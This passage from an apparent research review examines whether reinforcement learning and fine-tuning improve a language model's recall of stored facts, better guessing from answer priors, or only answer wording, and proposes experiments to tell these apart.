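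The researchers then separated the ability from the facts. They trained a model on the facts and then on their consequences, took the weight change from the second stage, and added it to another copy that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the animals that followed from these different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the weight change came from a model trained on the consequences without the facts, the rank was 8.38. The transferred change also contained some memorised answers, since the rank of the animals that followed from the original facts improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

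The experiment is good evidence that training can strengthen a way of using stored facts that also works for other facts. It used supervised training and invented relations, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* moved weights between models in a similar way and found that a model can retrieve a fact learned in fine-tuning while it processes the entity's name or at the last token before the answer. Sometimes retrieval at either point is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. A stronger retrieval step at the last token could help with many questions at once.

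A model that learns a fact from one kind of question can't always use it in another. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), models that answered without writing out their reasoning learned facts from simple questions. They could use a fact as a step in a two-step question only if it had appeared in the same position in two-step questions during training.

Facts also differ in how much they help a model with other facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact active if it supports conclusions beyond itself and inert if the model can only recall it. One test is whether a model that has learned to associate Paris with a crab extends the association to Munich. Recall predicted this transfer less well than how easily a linear function could read the known facts from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning.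 Accessibility measures recall, so it may be an imperfect guide to which training questions help with others.

### How many examples transfer needs

If a model retrieves many facts in the same way, training doesn't have to cover every fact. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, prove a version of this for a simplified network. In pretraining, the network stores each fact under one or more phrases for the same relation, such as "was born in" or "hails from". A question contains none of these phrases, so fine-tuning has to connect the question format to them. Once fine-tuning connects the format to a phrase, the network can also retrieve other facts stored under that phrase.

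What matters is then how many of the phrases the fine-tuning facts cover. Suppose there are *R* phrases and pretraining stored each of *N* fine-tuning facts under *K* of them, chosen at random. The average share of phrases that at least one fine-tuning fact covers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{R}\right)^N.$$

Ten facts with one phrase each cover 18 per cent of a set of 50 phrases, while ten facts with five phrases each cover 65 per cent, and a hundred facts with one phrase each cover 87 per cent. Xu and Chen prove that errors on held-out facts become rare once coverage is high enough, and that a model can fail to retrieve facts it has stored when coverage is too low. Their experiments with GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights, on data based on PopQA, followed the predicted trends.

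Coverage could explain why, in reinforcement learning, the model seems to learn much the same thing from the zero group as from the group with 3 to 64 correct samples. If the zero group already covers most of the ways the model retrieves stored facts, adding the other group would help little.

The theory fits less well with the experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning did little for accuracy on Natural Questions. Their models had already learned to follow instructions, so the question format was probably already connected to many stored facts. If so, the larger gain from reinforcement learning must come from something else, or from strengthening these connections in a way that supervised fine-tuning does not.

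Training on one fact may improve answers about another by reversing the shift of attention that Ghosal and colleagues describe. If training moves the model's attention back to the subject of the question, it would help with any question whose answer is stored in the weights.

### Correct answers without matching documents

One way to test whether a model learns a fact from certain text is to remove that text from the pretraining data. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, two studies (Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026; Cohen, Carré and colleagues, *Knowledgeless Language Models*, 2026) show that removing or anonymizing mentions of entities suppresses the learning of facts. This supports the usual view that a model learns a fact from text about the entities involved. But Nadkarni and colleagues found that neither removing text that names both entities in a fact nor retrieving the relevant documents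 fully explains which facts a model learns.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found in *From Data to Knowledge* that models answered correctly for some facts even though no matching text named both the subject and the answer. They suggest two reasons. Models may have an answer prior, a tendency to prefer certain answers regardless of the subject. A model that tends to answer "politician" to questions about occupations will be right about many politicians it has never read about. Models may also draw on related facts. For example, text that places a village near Kraków could lead a model to answer "Poland", although no sentence names both the village and the country.

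The removal experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues are consistent with both explanations. Their second model, trained on Common Corpus, answered 18.8 per cent of 601 facts correctly, and deleting the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.7 points. They counted an answer as correct only if it ranked first in three differently worded sentences, which a random ranking would achieve about once in a thousand facts. But an answer prior isn't random, and a model that prefers "Poland" for every village could pass all three versions.

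Influence scores in the Wikipedia model also suggest that text about other facts influences the model's answers. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 4 to 9 per cent expressed the same relation with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France. Another 2 to 13 per cent contained the wording of the relation but neither entity. Such sentences may help the model use the relation, though nobody retrained it without them to check.

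Held-out questions can still share an answer or a subject with training questions, so answer priors and related facts could also explain part of a gain from later training.

### Three explanations for one correct answer

Suppose a model answers the question about Rankin incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards, even though the reinforcement learning data contain nothing about him. The model may have become able to recall a fact it had already stored, it may have learned to guess better on questions about occupations, or only the form of its answer may have changed.

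The simplified network of Ghosal and colleagues shows the difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. In an invented example, the name raises the score of "politician" relative to "actor" by 1, and the question type lowers it by 1, before each is weighted by attention. If the name gets 40 per cent of the attention and the question type gets 60 per cent, the relative score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the model answers "actor".

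If training raises the attention on the name to 60 per cent, the relative score becomes +0.2 and the stored fact determines the answer. The same shift could correct the model's answer about a violinist it had called an actor. If training instead makes the question type favour "politician" by 1, the score becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = +1.0. The model then answers correctly about Rankin, but it will call some actors politicians.

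When only the form of the answer changes, by contrast, the model already had the right fact before the training. For example, its first answer might have been "member of parliament", which the judge rejected, and its new answer is "politician".

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Pass@k | People who appear in no training text | Retraining without the documents about Rankin |
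|---|---|---|---|
| A stored fact became accessible | Rises at small *k*, changes little at large *k* | No better than chance | The gain on this question disappears |
| The model makes a better guess | Rises at small *k*, changes little at large *k* if few answers are plausible | "Politician" becomes more common | The gain remains |
| The form of the answer changed | Rises under the judge, unchanged if people accept any correct wording | Same occupations in new words | The gain disappears, because no correct answer remains to reword |

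Pass@k distinguishes recall from guessing least well when the answer is a common occupation, because a large number of samples will usually include it either way. Yang and colleagues report curves that nearly meet, and this result therefore supports improved recall most clearly for questions whose answers are hard to guess. Plotting separate curves for personal names and common categories would show how much guessing contributes.

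Removing the documents about a fact from the pretraining data would separate recall from guessing. In the invented case, a model that has read nothing about Rankin can't use his name to find the answer. More attention to the name would leave "politician" behind by 0.4, while a new preference for politicians would put it ahead by 0.6. But the test requires pretraining two models, one with the documents and one without, and then training both with reinforcement learning. Researchers could use the same two models to test thousands of facts by removing all their documents together, though other deleted text might then affect the answers too.

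Researchers could run an easier test with invented people. They would first teach the model varied biographies of invented people with randomly assigned occupations, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. They would then use reinforcement learning to train it only on questions about real people. If there were 20 equally common occupations, always answering "politician" would score 5 per cent, so a large rise in accuracy on the invented people could not come from the model switching to one common answer. People would still need to regrade the answers to rule out a change in wording as the cause.

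Supervised fine-tuning trains directly on the reference answers, so it should teach the model which answers are common at least as well as reinforcement learning does. In existing results, it comes close to reinforcement learning on PopQA, so better guesses could explain much of the improvement there. It falls far behind on Natural Questions, so better guesses are unlikely to explain most of the gain from reinforcement learning on that benchmark. That gain more likely comes mainly from improved recall, and to a smaller extent from the form of the answers.

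Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also lower accuracy, which could hide a benefit from better guesses in this comparison. To check for this, researchers could ask the models from both methods about people who don't exist and compare how far each model's answers moved towards the common occupations.
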